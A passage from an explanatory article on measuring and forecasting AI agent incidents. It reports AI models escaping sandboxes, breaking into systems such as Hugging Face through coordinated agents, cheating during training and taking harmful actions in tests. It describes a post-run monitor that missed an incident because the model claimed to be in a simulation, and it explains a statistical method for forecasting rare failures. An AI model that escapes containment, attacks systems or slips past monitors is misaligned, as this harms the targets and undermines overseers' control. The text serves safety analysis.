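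Companies also decide which incidents outsiders can count. In METR's catalogue of agent incidents, which predates the intrusion, 21 cases come from Anthropic's published model assessments and three from an OpenAI blog post. METR warned that it could not rule out much more severe incidents that companies had missed or not disclosed. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said there was still no clear standard for reporting misbehaviour that does not look like an ordinary security breach. A company that discloses more incidents will look worse than its peers, at least until they all follow the same reporting rules.

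### Pauses, patches and new models

AI companies effectively replace their models every few months, whereas engineers can drain a moving slope but not replace it. After July, the companies also changed how they trained and tested their models.

OpenAI locked away the weights of the research model behind the attack, tightened its sandboxes and delayed its largest training runs. The journalist Alex Heath, quoted on the blog thezvi, reported that training of the company's next model, Astra, had stopped for two weeks and that a larger run was still on hold. In September OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. Anthropic stopped outside hacking tests of unreleased models, suspended its riskier training tasks for several weeks, and built a monitor that blocks attempts to leave a sandbox before they take effect. It also asked outside testers to check that each task can be solved,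 because agents given impossible tasks tend to look for other ways to finish.

Anthropic had started fixing problems in its training before the break-ins became known. In February it discarded three days of training after seeing signs of cheating. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of the tasks. These measures did not prevent the incidents, although Anthropic suspects that they prevented worse ones.

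Replacing a model can change the risk abruptly, and a trend line fitted to the old model does not account for that change. Anthropic built a simulated version of the incident with the malicious package. Claude Mythos 5, the model involved in the real incident, took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. With the newer models, a company could run the test more than two and a half times as often without recording more harmful actions.

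The 30 percent figure may also be a poor guide to behaviour on real systems, which could be better or worse. In this test, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

### Will it happen again?

According to Mills, some people at OpenAI regard the July intrusion at Hugging Face as a one-off because it involved an unreleased model in an unusual test. They expect better controls to make future incidents less severe, and security researchers agree that simple fixes would have prevented parts of what happened. On this view, the intrusion is a poor basis for projecting a trend because the conditions that produced it no longer exist.

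Other executives and safety researchers doubt that companies can prevent all such behaviour. The new models keep trying after setbacks and find routes that no human had thought of, so a list of forbidden actions will always have gaps. OpenAI also expects other companies' models, including ones anyone can download, to reach similar abilities soon, and its own repairs would not affect those models.

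The incidents elsewhere support the second view, at least for break-ins by single agents, because they happened at several companies and had different technical causes. OpenAI's agents got out through software flaws, while Anthropic's models used a connection left open by mistake. This support does not extend to attacks by hundreds of cooperating agents, since Anthropic found no coordination in any of its four cases. Attacks on that scale may be rare even if smaller incidents continue.

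Incidents are hard to sort by cause. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures, but by September it had concluded that the models had reasoned with a bias towards carrying on and had acted recklessly. An analyst who counts only incidents with a particular cause may have to reclassify some long after they happened.

### Rates per run

Companies know how many tests they run, so they can calculate incident rates, which news and social-media counts lack. Mills reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to leave its sandbox in 1.5 percent of runs in one set of adversarial tests, in which the model could not complete the task without leaving. At that rate, 100,000 runs would produce 1,500 attempts. If the company then doubled the number of runs every month, attempts would rise to 3,000 and then 6,000 over the next two months without any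 change in the model.

A rate also makes real changes easier to detect. If runs are independent, the count of 1,500 attempts would typically vary by about 38 through chance. A newer model that made 1,700 attempts in the same number of runs would almost certainly be more prone to such attempts, even though the rate would have risen only from 1.5 to 1.7 percent.

It is harder to choose a denominator for the rate of real break-ins. Anthropic's first review found six in 141,006 runs, or one in 23,500. The fourth incident brings the total to seven. The later search covered 481 million transcripts and found no new break-ins. Dividing seven by that number gives one in 69 million. This rate is almost 3,000 times lower because the search covered so many more transcripts, many of them from other kinds of work. The best denominator would be the number of hacking tests that actually had internet access.

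Runs are also not always independent. About 700 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched attacked Hugging Face, a rate of a few percent at most. Because they acted together through one message board, a repeat of the experiment might produce hundreds of attackers or none, so the average rate is of little use for predicting the next result.

Even a good incident rate depends on which incidents the monitor detects. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after a run, and it would have missed the incident with the malicious package. The model repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was occurring.

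### Forecasting failures too rare to see in tests

A developer may test a model on a few thousand queries and then release it to users who send billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the small test to estimate how risky the worst of those billions of queries will be.

Each query has some probability, p, of producing a particular bad behaviour. Researchers can estimate p by sending the same query many times. For a specific output, they can calculate p directly, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible output. Researchers can therefore measure the probability of a behaviour before anyone has seen it happen.

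The next step uses extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Jones and colleagues convert each probability into a score that rises with p:

s = −ln(−ln p)

Among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share that scores above s falls in a roughly straight line:

ln(share above s) = b − a · s

Here a and b come from fitting the highest scores in the test. The researchers extend the line to a share of 1/n, the level that about one query in n will exceed. Solving for the probability at that level, p_n, gives

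−ln p_n = C · n^(−1/a), with C = e^(−b/a)

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore multiplies −ln p_n by the same factor, which is 0.75 in the invented example below.

| Number of queries (n) | −ln p_n | Chance that the riskiest query produces the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 1 in 8.9 million |
| 1,000 | 12 | 1 in 163,000 |
| 10,000 | 9 | 1 in 8,100 |
| 100,000 | 6.75 | 1 in 850 |
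| 1,000,000 | 5.06 | 1 in 160 |

Sending each of 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly not produce the behaviour. The riskiest of a million queries, however, has a 1 in 160 chance of producing it. Every row describes the same model with a different number of queries.

Jones and colleagues found that their forecasts held for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. The behaviours they forecast included helping with dangerous chemistry and taking actions to gain power. Their method, like the inverse-rate method, extends a straight line beyond the data, but against the number of queries instead of time. It does not require an accelerating rate or a single body that breaks. It can give a rough date if the developer knows how quickly use will grow, since a model that receives a million queries a day reaches the number of queries in the last row of the table in one day.

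The forecast fails if the line stops being straight beyond the tested range, or if users send different kinds of queries from those in the test. Someone must also specify the behaviour in advance, and Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. In 2026 researchers worked on training models to fail in predictable ways, which would help if it made small tests a more reliable guide to rare failures.

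The method is harder to apply to long agent runs than to single answers. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents took about 10 to 34 hours of active work each, so repeating each task thousands of times would be slow and expensive. The method also treats each query separately, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face shared what they found. METR concluded that together they reached milestones that none could have reached alone, and a forecast based on testing agents one at a time would not have accounted for that.
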